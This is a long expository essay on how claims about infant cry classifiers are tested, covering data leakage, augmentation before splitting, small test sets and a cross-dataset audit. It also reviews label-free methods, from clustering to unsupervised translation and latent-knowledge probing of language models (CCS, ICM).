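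*Neural Transfer Learning for Cry-based Diagnosis of Perinatal Asphyxia* (Onu, Lebensold and colleagues, 2019) reports that the collection has 340 pieces of cry recordings from six babies with asphyxia, or about 57 per baby. Suppose someone puts a random fifth of the pieces in the test set. The chance that all of the roughly 56 other pieces from a test piece's baby also land in the test set is about 0.2⁵⁶, which is effectively zero, so the training set will almost certainly include some of them. A program could therefore appear to detect asphyxia by learning what these six babies sound like.

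The remedy is a group split, which puts all recordings of one baby or one session in the same set. Onu and colleagues used one and got an average recall of 86.5% over the two classes, normal and asphyxia. They say two earlier studies overestimated performance by splitting the data by piece. But their best model's recall for asphyxia was 84.1%, only 1.2 points below the 85.3% in the better of those studies. The models were different, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the split.

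A group split seems to give more modest results for the causes of crying. Gorin and colleagues used hospital recordings from Nigeria, Brazil and Canada, which medical or research staff had labeled as pain, hunger or discomfort. They put each patient's recordings in either the training set or the test set, never both, and their best model had an AUC of about 76%. AUC is the probability that a program scores a random clip from a class higher than a random clip from outside it, so guessing gives 50%. The model clearly did better than guessing, but it may have been detecting how intense the cries were.

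### Making copies before splitting

Researchers often enlarge a small dataset by augmentation, which means adding altered copies of its clips. This is a reasonable way to train a model, but if they make the copies before splitting the data, versions of the same cry end up in both the training set and the test set.

Hammoud, Getahun and colleagues (2024) report 96.39% accuracy on Donate-a-Cry in *Machine learning-based infant crying interpretation*. They added noisy copies of the clips not labelled hungry until the classes were about equal in size.

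| Class | Original clips | After augmentation | Versions of each clip, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 382 | 382 | 1 |
| Discomfort | 27 | 405 | 15 |
| Tired | 24 | 384 | 16 |
| Belly pain | 16 | 384 | 24 |
| Burping | 8 | 384 | 48 |
| Total | 457 | 1,939 | |

They then used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. They don't say outright that they made the copies before this split, but the accuracy figures show that the test clips almost certainly came from the enlarged set. A fifth of its 1,939 clips is about 388, and the two best results, 96.39% and 96.13%, match 374 and 373 correct answers out of 388. A fifth of the original 457 clips would be 91 or 92, and no whole number of correct answers out of either gives 96.39%.

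A program could get a perfect score on this test without having learned anything about cries. It would only need to check whether a test clip resembled a training clip with a label other than "hungry", then copy that label if it did and answer "hungry" if it didn't. K-nearest neighbors, one of the classifiers Hammoud and colleagues tried, works in much the same way, labeling a clip by the most similar clips in the training set, and it scored up to 95.88%.

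A program could also separate "hungry" from nearly everything else by detecting only the added noise, because none of the hungry clips has it and only 75 of the 1,557 clips in the other four classes are originals. This may be why the best classifiers reached 95.88% accuracy using only the zero-crossing rate, which counts how often the sound wave changes sign. Added noise tends to increase that count.

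The correct order is to split the original clips by baby, or at least by recording, and then alter only the training clips. The test set would then contain one or two burping clips instead of about 77, which would provide very little evidence about how well the model recognizes burping.

### Recognizing the baby, the session or the microphone

Even without copies, a program can sometimes score well by recognizing who or what it has heard before. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain this with four imaginary people. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 meters per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed would be little help in diagnosing a fifth person. But if each person has ten records, some of them in the training set, a program can diagnose all four perfectly by learning,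 for example, that anyone who walks at 0.4 is the slower healthy person.

They found the same effect in phone-sensor recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, walking, climbing stairs or lying down. When each person's records could appear in both the training and test data, the program was wrong about 2% of the time. When it was tested on people who were not in the training data, the error fell from 27% with two people in the dataset to about 7% with 30. In simulations, the gap was also largest with few people, who are easier to tell apart. Saeb and colleagues found that almost half of the relevant studies of phones and wearable sensors had mixed records in this way. More recently, *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* found that using one person's heart recordings in both training and testing can significantly inflate performance.

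Babies are at least partly recognizable from their cries. In *CryCeleb*, Budaghyan, Onu and colleagues (2023) released cries from 786 newborns and held a contest to decide whether two recordings came from the same baby. The winning system had an equal error rate of 25.8%, meaning that when it is set so the two error rates match, it wrongly rejects about a quarter of true matches and wrongly accepts about a quarter of false ones. Picking out a baby is easier in a small group, and the best model in the speech-model study correctly identified which of 23 babies was crying 72% of the time. However, that study allowed recordings from the same session in both the training and test data, so the models may have partly recognized the room. The Saint-Étienne researchers kept sessions separate and got 28%, though with a different method.

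A model can use a baby's identity to predict the label only if that baby's cries tend to have the same label. Recognizing the session often helps more, because all the clips from one bout of crying usually share both a label and a background.

Accuracy figures from small hospital datasets are especially likely to be too high. *An Efficient Classification of Neonates Cry Using Extreme Gradient Boosting-Assisted Grouped-Support-Vector Network* used 1,002 cries from 29 newborns at a Taiwanese hospital, about 35 per baby, with ten-fold cross-validation. Unless the researchers kept all of each baby's cries in the same fold, nearly every test cry would have had others from the same baby in the training set.

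A group split doesn't remove every difference between recordings that correlates with the label. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, a reply to Saeb and colleagues, Little describes "an important problem" that holding out whole people doesn't fix. For example, if the pain cries come from a clinic and the milder ones from homes, a program that recognizes the room will do just as well on babies it has never heard. To catch this, researchers would have to record both kinds of cry in both places.

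### Very small test sets

A program that is right 88.4% of the time still has a 2.5% chance of getting 30 out of 30 clips right, because 0.884³⁰ ≈ 0.025. The usual 95% confidence interval for a perfect score on 30 clips therefore runs from 88.4% to 100%.

Two of Wu's encoders classified all 30 clips in a test correctly. Wu gives a lower limit of 88.4% for their accuracy, and 96.0% after pooling three runs. The 96.0% limit is too high if the runs used the same 30 clips, because retesting a clip doesn't provide independent evidence.

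Recordings from the same baby cause a similar problem. If *m* clips come from each baby, and ρ is the correlation between a program's results on two clips from the same baby, then *n* clips are worth only about

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For the 340 asphyxia pieces from six babies, even a moderate correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number to about 12. Onu and colleagues put a fifth of their data in the test set, so their careful split probably left only one or two babies with asphyxia to test on. Had the split put different babies in the test set, the result might have changed a lot.

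Macro-F1 is unstable when a class is rare. If a five-class test set contains only one burping clip, whether the model classifies that clip correctly can change macro-F1 by as much as 0.2.

Researchers can also exaggerate performance by testing many programs on the same small set and highlighting the best. Hammoud and colleagues report results for 51 combinations of features and classifiers. If 51 programs each had a 50% chance of being right on any clip, independently of one another, the best would typically score about 62% on 92 clips by luck alone.

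### Wu's audit of four collections

Wu looked for several of these problems in four public collections: Donate-a-Cry, CryClass, the Baby Crying Sound Dataset and DeepInfant. The collections overlapped heavily, and Wu removed 1,247 duplicate files, 781 from the Baby Crying Sound Dataset and 466 from DeepInfant. The "hungry" files in the Baby Crying Sound Dataset were identical to Donate-a-Cry's, and DeepInfant's first version was a repackaged Donate-a-Cry. Anyone who trained a model on one of these collections and tested it on another would have been testing partly on the training data.

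After the removals and label mapping, 1,496 clips were left, only 46 of them from DeepInfant. Wu also kept only one copy from each of the 349 groups of identical recordings with conflicting labels, so these conflicts didn't carry over into the later tests.

A check for identical files missed some duplicates. Wu compared the sounds themselves and found 13 pairs of CryClass clips, split between training and test, that had the same waveform saved in different files. In the Baby Crying Sound Dataset, overlapping slices of one recording of laughter were in both training and test. When Wu removed 65 suspicious test clips, scores within each collection changed by between −0.072 and +0.015, so these particular leaks seem to have made little difference.

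The CLAP encoder had a macro-F1 of 1.000 on the Baby Crying Sound Dataset but 0.219 on Donate-a-Cry, partly because the tasks differed. After Wu's removals, the Baby Crying Sound Dataset had no hunger class, but it had a class of laughter and noise, which should be much easier to tell from crying than hunger is from tiredness.

Wu then trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on another. For a fair comparison, they all had the same task, which was to separate pain or discomfort from everything else. Arranged by training and test collection, the scores form a transfer matrix. To summarize it, Wu uses a negative-transfer ratio:

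1 − (average score on other collections / average score on the training collection's own test clips)

A positive ratio means that scores are lower away from home. The ratio was positive for all four encoders and for the hand-designed features, ranging from 0.194 to 0.345. CLAP, for example, averaged 0.78 at home and about 0.52 elsewhere. Random guessing would score at most about 0.5. With laughter and noise removed, the ratios were mostly higher, from 0.239 to 0.461.

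Scores were significantly lower away from home in 18 of 30 comparisons. The abstract gives 17, and slightly lower figures for several other results. The tables in the body are probably more reliable, because an outside check had found a programming error and Wu reran the affected experiments.

Donate-a-Cry was an exception. Every program did better on its test clips after training on CryClass than after training on Donate-a-Cry itself.

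| Macro-F1 for pain or discomfort against the rest | Donate-a-Cry test, trained on Donate-a-Cry | Donate-a-Cry test, trained on CryClass | CryClass test, trained on CryClass | CryClass test, trained on Donate-a-Cry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 0.422 | 0.695 | 0.730 | 0.561 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.571 | 0.786 | 0.736 | 0.590 |
| CLAP | 0.508 | 0.749 | 0.829 | 0.597 |
| AST | 0.521 | 0.623 | 0.798 | 0.637 |
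| Hand-designed features | 0.435 | 0.455 | 0.816 | 0.555 |

None of these five improvements was statistically significant on its own. Wu thinks CryClass may help because it is larger and more varied. When Wu cut the CryClass training set to 315 clips, the size of Donate-a-Cry's, the three encoders tested still did better with CryClass, so size can't be the whole explanation. The number of pain clips may matter more. Donate-a-Cry has 43 clips of belly pain or discomfort, which would put about 30 in its training set. Judging by Wu's majority-vote score for CryClass, 315 of its clips would include at least 115 of pain or discomfort.

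Some recordings also appeared in both collections as re-encoded copies. Removing the 312 suspect clips increased CryClass's advantage, so leakage doesn't explain it.

Wu also trained classifiers on the two collections together to tell hunger from pain. In the "naive merge", "hungry" in one collection and "Hungry" in the other counted as different answers during training. In the "mapped" version, both became "hunger".

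| Macro-F1 for hunger against pain | Same collection only | Best other collection | Naive merge | Mapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, tested on Donate-a-Cry | 0.571 | 0.786 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
| CLAP, tested on Donate-a-Cry | 0.508 | 0.749 | 0.435 | 0.806 |
| wav2vec 2.0, tested on CryClass | 0.736 | 0.590 | 0.761 | 0.800 |
| CLAP, tested on CryClass | 0.829 | 0.597 | 0.840 | 0.911 |

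Mapping the labels always beat the naive merge, by up to 0.371. Wu says it was the best method in all four settings, but the table shows it was best in three. In the fourth, wav2vec 2.0 did better on Donate-a-Cry after training on CryClass alone. Treating "hungry" and "Hungry" as the same word might have produced much of the gain, and Wu acknowledges not testing this. The result is therefore good evidence for matching labels before merging, but only weak evidence for Wu's particular list of needs.

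The audit has other limits. Its only author, Wu, works for a company, Shenzhen Coddie Technology, and set the mapping rules without a second person checking them. Wu used group splits, but a group was often not a single baby. In Donate-a-Cry a group was an app installation, and in the Baby Crying Sound Dataset it was a single clip. Some tests used very little data, including one on a collection with only two pain clips.

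The audit also doesn't show how well a fully trained model could do on Donate-a-Cry. Carefully training most of wav2vec 2.0 raised its macro-F1 for telling hunger from pain in CryClass from 0.736 to about 0.82. On Donate-a-Cry, Wu tried only a cruder method, which was unstable and lowered the score from 0.580 to 0.456. Testing DACH-TIC on unaltered clips, with whole groups held out, could resolve much of the doubt about its result.

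### Keeping babies and sessions apart

*LMU-Based Sequential Learning and Posterior Ensemble Fusion for Cross-Domain Infant Cry Classification*, from March 2026, split its data more carefully. For Baby2020, the researchers kept each baby and session on one side of the split. Baby_Crying doesn't identify the babies, so they kept each session on one side. They averaged the results over five random splits.

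| Training | Macro-F1 on Baby2020 | Macro-F1 on Baby_Crying |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Other collection | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Both collections merged | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Two separate classifiers, answers combined | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Most of the fall from about 0.77 to about 0.27 may come from the labels rather than from a failure to generalize. As the paper describes the method, one classifier could output hungry, awake or sleepy, and the other could output hug, uncomfortable or sleepy. Only "sleepy" was on both lists. A classifier tested on the other collection would therefore get an F1 of zero for two of the three classes, so its macro-F1 couldn't exceed 0.33 however well it recognized sleepy cries.

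A score of 0.27 would then mean an F1 of about 0.81 for "sleepy". Always answering "sleepy" on Baby2020 would give 0.63, so the classifier may have transferred fairly well on the one label it could use. This is tentative because the paper gives different lists of Baby_Crying's classes elsewhere.

In the last row of the table, the researchers adjust each classifier's probabilities to reduce overconfidence, then give the more confident classifier more weight for the shared label. This worked better than merging the data, with an average of 0.64 against 0.57, but a confident wrong prediction can still outweigh a less confident correct one.

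The scores within each collection are more impressive. Guessing among three classes gives a macro-F1 of about 0.33, while the program scored 0.76 on babies who weren't in its training data. That is also much higher than the Saint-Étienne classifiers' scores, though "awake" and "sleepy" are different targets from hunger and isolation. The program may have learned how sleepy babies cry, or that parents record sleepy babies in quieter rooms, or it may have reproduced a rule about sound that somebody used to cut and label the long recordings. Using different babies for training and testing doesn't help researchers choose among these explanations.

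### What a clean test still measures

Suppose a team avoids every problem in this section. It tests its program on thousands of babies who were not in the training data, in new homes and with new microphones, and the program matches the label every time.

If the labels record what stopped the crying, a program can match them all and still often be wrong about why the babies cried. In the invented household where parents always try feeding first, 40 of 100 crying babies are hungry, but the parents write "hunger" 72 times. Of those 72 labels, 36 are right, as are 24 of the other 28. A program that matches all 100 labels is therefore right about only 60 of the babies, the same number as a program that always answers "not hungry".

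Better splits can't reveal this, because the parents make the same mistakes in the training homes and the test homes.

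## Learning from the signals alone, without labels

If labels for cries are doubtful, a model could perhaps learn without them. Unlabeled recordings are easy to collect, and language models learn mostly from unlabeled text. A program could group a million cries by sound alone, and the groups might match the babies' needs.

The trouble is that groups come without names, and the clearest groups may have nothing to do with needs.

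### Sorting cries into groups

Clustering divides data into groups of similar items. In k-means, a common method, the user chooses the number of groups, *k*. The program places *k* centers among the data, assigns each item to the nearest center, and moves each center to the average of the items assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This tends to make the total squared distance between items and their centers small.

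Suppose Anna's cries have a pitch of 350 hertz when she is hungry and 370 when she is tired, while Ben's are at 500 and 520. If the program groups these four cries by baby, each cry is 10 hertz from its group's center, and the squared distances add up to 4 × 10² = 400. If it groups them by need, each cry is 75 hertz from the center, and the total is 4 × 75² = 22,500. With *k* = 2, the best grouping is therefore by baby, although both babies always cry 20 hertz lower when they are hungry.

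Subtracting each baby's average pitch would solve this. Both babies would then be at −10 when hungry and +10 when tired, and k-means would group the cries by need. But this works only if someone knows which difference to remove. Real recordings also differ in the room, the microphone, the baby's age and how upset the baby is, and any of these differences could be the strongest one left.

Clustering can work well when the difference of interest is large. *Infant Cry Detection Using Causal Temporal Representation* used it to separate crying from background sound in Donate-a-Cry. With two groups, the method classified 90% of short audio slices correctly, compared with 94% for the best model trained on labels. Accuracy fell to 70% with four groups and 67% with six. A version that set the number of groups automatically reached 74%. The high accuracy therefore depended on knowing in advance to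 use two groups. Someone also had to identify which group contained the crying, which is easy for anyone who can listen to the clips.

### Learning by prediction

Self-supervised learning makes a training task out of the data itself. For example, a program may hide part of a recording and train a network to pick the missing part out of several candidates. The network gets no human labels, but it has to learn regularities in the sound to do well.

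*Speech transformer models for extracting information from baby cries* tested two networks, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, each trained only on unlabeled speech, more than 50,000 hours of it. On the Saint-Étienne recordings, simple classifiers using the networks' output identified the right baby out of 23 about half the time, 11 or 12 times as often as chance. They identified the cause of the cry 41% to 43% of the time, about 1.3 times as often as chance. On CryCeleb, which has 786 babies, they identified the right baby for 6% and 11% of cries, compared with about 0.13% by chance. Recognizing the room may have helped identify the baby, but either way the networks' output contains much more information about who and where the baby is than about what the baby needs.

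One would expect this from a prediction task. A baby's voice and the hum of a heater stay much the same throughout a recording, so they help a network fill in a missing part of it. Hunger also lasts throughout the recording, but it helps only if it changes the sound.

The classifiers that predicted the cause of a cry still learned from labels. Self-supervised learning can reduce the number of labels needed to train such a classifier, but it doesn't make the labels more reliable.

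### Why more recordings don't settle it

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proved that unlabeled data can't reveal the separate hidden factors behind it without further assumptions.

Suppose the sound of a cry depends on two hidden quantities, hunger *h* and tiredness *t*, which are independent and each follow the standard bell curve. Now define two new quantities:

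*u* = (*h* + *t*)/√2 and *v* = (*h* − *t*)/√2

The mixtures *u* and *v* are also independent, and each follows the standard bell curve. Any rule that produces a sound from *h* and *t* can be rewritten to produce the same sound from *u* and *v*, because *h* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *t* = (*u* − *v*)/√2. The two rules generate the same recordings with the same probabilities. A program therefore can't determine from recordings alone, even infinitely many of them, whether the underlying variables are hunger and tiredness or two mixtures of them. This is another failure of identifiability, like the case of the three annotators who shared a cue.

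Extra assumptions can make the hidden factors identifiable, but only if they hold. The cry detection paper cites a theorem under which its method recovers the hidden conditions "up to label swapping", meaning that it finds the right groups but not their names. The theorem assumes that each condition produces sufficiently different sound, and that two successive slices of audio are enough to determine the condition. These assumptions are reasonable for crying and background noise, but applying them to hunger and loneliness means assuming that the two produce different cries, which is what researchers are trying to find out.

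### Translating without a dictionary

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) nevertheless make a serious argument that a model can sometimes learn meanings from unlabeled signals. They developed it with sperm whales in mind in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. They work with Project CETI, which studies whale communication and funded the paper. Programs can already translate between English and French with few or no paired sentences to learn from, and the researchers ask when this could work for a language that shares neither grammar nor topics with ours.

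A correct translation can be defined as the one that an imaginary mermaid, fluent in both whale and English, would give. A translator's error rate is then the share of whale messages that it translates differently from her. Since nobody can consult the mermaid, the program relies on a prior, which rates how plausible each English text is as something a whale might say. A language model could supply this prior. The program then chooses the translator whose translations are the most plausible taken together.

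In one example, a speaker has just returned from the reef and then mentions seeing many sea turtles there. If a translator renders the first "reef" as "ocean basin", the opening sentences are still about as plausible as before. But the language model GPT-3 assigned the whole text a probability about 10,000 times lower, because the speaker now returns from one place and then talks about another. Changing every "reef" to "basin" removes the mismatch, but the text is still about 1,000 times less probable than the original, presumably because turtles don't live deep in the ocean. One such mistake might go unnoticed, but over thousands of messages a wrong translator would produce more and more nonsense.

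Relations between words help too. Suppose you have three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and you know in English that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring and herring eat tiny crustaceans. *Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, so it should be "shark". Then *eog* must be "salmon" and *bennog* "herring".

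Goldwasser and colleagues prove how well this works in two simplified models of language. In the first, each language describes a random network of such relations. With high probability, the error is at most of the order of

log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *n* is the number of things that can be named in the target language, *r* the number that can be named in the source language, *d* the average number of relations per thing, α the agreement between the two networks (from 0 to 1), and *m* the number of source sentences. More recordings shrink only the second term. The first term shrinks only if the language describes more relations or has more in common with the prior.

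The second model assumes no grammar, only that some share α of possible texts is nonsense in both languages. The error is then at most of the order of

ln |Θ| / (α × min(*m*, |*T*|))

where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators and |*T*| is the number of different texts in the source language. So in both models a more complex language is easier to translate, because wrong translators have more opportunities to produce nonsense.

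These results depend on three strong assumptions: different messages have different translations, the correct translator is among the candidates, and the prior never rules out a true translation. The theorems don't account for how much computation the search would take, and the paper's experiments use only artificial languages. The results show that unsupervised translation is possible in principle for a rich enough language, but they don't show that whales have such a language.

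### Do cries qualify?

Cries seem to be a poor fit for learning without labels, because the proposed messages are so few and so simple. Suppose a program has found five groups of cries that correspond to five needs. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match the groups to the needs. "Hungry" has no internal parts to compare with the parts of other messages, so the program can use little besides how common each group is. If the needs account for 40%, 25%, 25%, 5% and 5% of cries, four of the 120 matchings fit equally well. Someone would also have to label cries to get those percentages.

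With only 120 candidate translators, α at its maximum of 0.5 and 99% confidence, the formal version of the second theorem limits the error to less than 100% only if the language has more than about 2,100 different texts. Below that number, the limit is uninformative. A real case might need fewer texts, since the theorem covers the worst case, but five is far below 2,100.

Context would help more than additional sound. If one group of cries usually came three hours after a feed and ended with another feed, "hungry" would be a sensible name for it. But people already use the time since the last feed and the action that stopped the crying as proxies to label cries, so the program would be using the same doubtful evidence to name its groups instead of to train a classifier.

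Researchers who study animals can test a proposed meaning by playing the call back and watching how hearers respond. In a 1980 experiment, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played vervet alarm calls to vervet monkeys from a hidden loudspeaker. The monkeys tended to run into the trees after a leopard call and look up after an eagle call. Since no predator was near, the calls themselves must have caused the different responses.

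Playing a signal back to its hearers could support a translation of whale calls, but it is less useful for cries, because the hearers are adults. Adults respond faster to more distressed cries, yet in the Saint-Étienne experiments they named the cause barely more often than chance. Playback therefore supports the meaning "this baby is very upset" but gives little support to "this baby is hungry".

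### Looking for truth inside a language model

Unlike infant cries, language models provide a very rich signal and contain a great deal of stored knowledge. They are also useful for testing label-free methods, because researchers can train on questions with the known answers hidden, then check the results against those answers.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to use information inside a model to find out whether a statement is true, even when the model's output is false. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

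For each question, CCS makes a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs both through the model and records the activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the text. To remove the obvious difference between the two endings, it subtracts the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No". It then trains a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the text is true.

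Let *p*⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ its output for the "No" text. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

Neither part of the loss uses the correct answers. The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would let the probe answer 0.5 to everything, so the second part rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability toward zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

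Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. CCS also stayed accurate when prompts contained deliberately wrong answers. In one model, UnifiedQA, these lowered the accuracy of direct questions from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at 82% to 84%.

As with clustering, the groups have no names. The loss is the same whether the probe gives true statements high scores and false ones low scores, or the reverse. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test set, which requires the correct answers, though they also suggest a way to choose without them.

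### Bananas, sheds and Alice

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the probe may have found something other than truth. That is a more serious problem than not knowing which of its outputs means "true".

A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the question contains the word "banana". If the probe outputs *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the word appears, and *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1 when it doesn't, the two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero. A probe that tracks truth perfectly has the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the finding by Locatello and colleagues.

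The proof shows only that such probes exist, and training might still favor ones that track truth. To test this, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS and two simpler methods had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but with the added words their accuracy fell to 50%, the chance level. The simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes.

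In a more realistic test, each prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, about the review. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the one expressed in the review. In another test, examples in the prompt showed that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers about companies and the correct answers on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

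*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a hidden assumption in CCS. The method removes the strongest difference within each pair, which is the "Yes" or "No" at the end, and relies on the next strongest being knowledge. This carries the same risk as subtracting each baby's average pitch and assuming that what remains is hunger.

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that many features of a model behave like truth, too many for people using CCS to list them and pick the right one. To predict internet text, it helps a model to represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent too. Stricter rules of logic would exclude the banana feature but might not exclude Alice's opinion.

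### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this with a stronger requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. It gives each set of labels the score

*U* = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

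For the first part of the score, the model calculates each label's probability after reading all the other labeled examples. Labels score well if they seem to follow one idea that the model can pick up from examples. The second part penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one math problem as correct. Without it, giving everything the same label could also score well. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts.

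Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most probable, given the current labels.
3. If this causes a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls, keep it anyway with a probability that depends on the size of the fall and shrinks as the search goes on.
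5. Return to step 2, sometimes revising earlier labels.

Step 4 helps the search escape a poor start. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth.

The researchers then trained models on the resulting labels and compared these models with ones trained on the answer key or, for Alpaca, on ordinary human labels.

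| Task | CCS | ICM | Answer key or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

On the blog posts, human judges were only about 60% accurate, so training on their labels would have hidden an ability that the method elicited. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it performed as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on math and code. In an earlier write-up, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an assistant based on the smaller Haiku 3.5 outperformed the version trained with human supervision.

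The paper also includes a task on which ICM should fail. The model has to pick the better of two poems, and the correct answers follow the taste of someone who likes only poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. ICM can bring out a concept only if it is already salient, meaning prominent in what the model has learned.

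*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why this works. It defines coherence as the joint probability a model assigns to all its answers, and shows that seeking coherent answers amounts to preferring answers that are simple, as measured by the model's own probabilities. This helps when those probabilities are close to those of the process that produced the true answers. The model learned them from its original training text, so that text supplies the supervision.

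### What later tests found

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, one of whom also co-authored ICM, reported in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods do nearly as well. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labeled ones, apparently because even wrongly labeled examples show what the task is. Feeding a model's answers back to it as examples, while enforcing consistency, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

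They also found leakage in TruthfulQA, where the consistency rule used the answer key to decide which answers to a question must share a label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the key marks London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg wrong. If the model strongly rejects London, the rule forces it to reject Saint Petersburg too, even if it would otherwise have accepted that answer. The 90.9% is therefore probably too high.

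With the published ICM code, the accuracy of the labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples improved results with correct labels by around ten percentage points, but mostly didn't improve results with the simple label-free methods. ICM itself wasn't tested at that size.

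*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) later used ICM, also with some success, to predict how people in different countries and political groups answer survey questions. On questions from an international survey, ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the real survey answers. Labels that were just as accurate but less coherent did about eight points worse. Results improved a lot for Turkey and Jordan but not significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and they got worse for Brazil. With one small model, ICM's examples made results worse on three of four datasets.

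Coherence is useful when a model's main idea about a subject is right, but a false idea can be just as coherent. Some training methods reward a model for giving the answer it reached in most of its attempts. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) points out that this assumes consistent answers tend to be correct.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when something else is more salient than the truth. When a prompt said that a character agreed with one of two math solutions, most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. Combining several methods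 or adding some easy labeled examples helped only sometimes. They didn't test ICM, but they did test the method of feeding answers back, which takes less compute and had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's.

The methods were also too confident about questions with no factual answer. On a mix of math solutions and political opinions, they were often as confident about the opinions as about the math. According to a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the method that feeds answers back ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

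Anyone who tried ICM on cries would face both problems. Labeling all of Anna's cries "hungry" and all of Ben's "tired" would make the labels very easy to predict from one another. A model trained on internet data about babies might avoid that, but it would have learned what a hungry cry is from parents' captions, parenting advice and videos about "neh". If those sources are wrong, the most coherent labels would repeat their errors. Canavan and colleagues could detect such failures because they had the correct answers to their test questions, and they warn that without those answers a method may fail unnoticed.

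## Validating a claim when the truth cannot be checked

Researchers who train programs to detect illness from babies' cries can check whether the programs are right, because a doctor can examine the baby. There is no such examination for hunger, so researchers who want to detect it need other evidence. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s with anxiety and intelligence, and in principle their solution also works for cries.

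### When a doctor can supply the answer

Onu, Latremouille and colleagues (2023), in *A cry for help*, tried to detect brain injury in newborns who had lacked oxygen around birth. They enrolled 2,631 babies at five hospitals in Nigeria, Brazil and Canada. Clinicians graded each baby as normal or as having a mild, moderate or severe injury, using a version of the Sarnat score, a standard bedside examination of signs including alertness and muscle tone. At each examination, the researchers also recorded the baby's crying on a phone held 10 to 15 centimeters from its mouth.

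The researchers' program had an AUC of 92.5% on recordings they had set aside. When they set it to identify 80% of the healthy babies as healthy, it detected 88.7% of the injured ones. It was better at detecting moderate and severe injuries (an AUC of 95.0%) than mild ones (88.3%).

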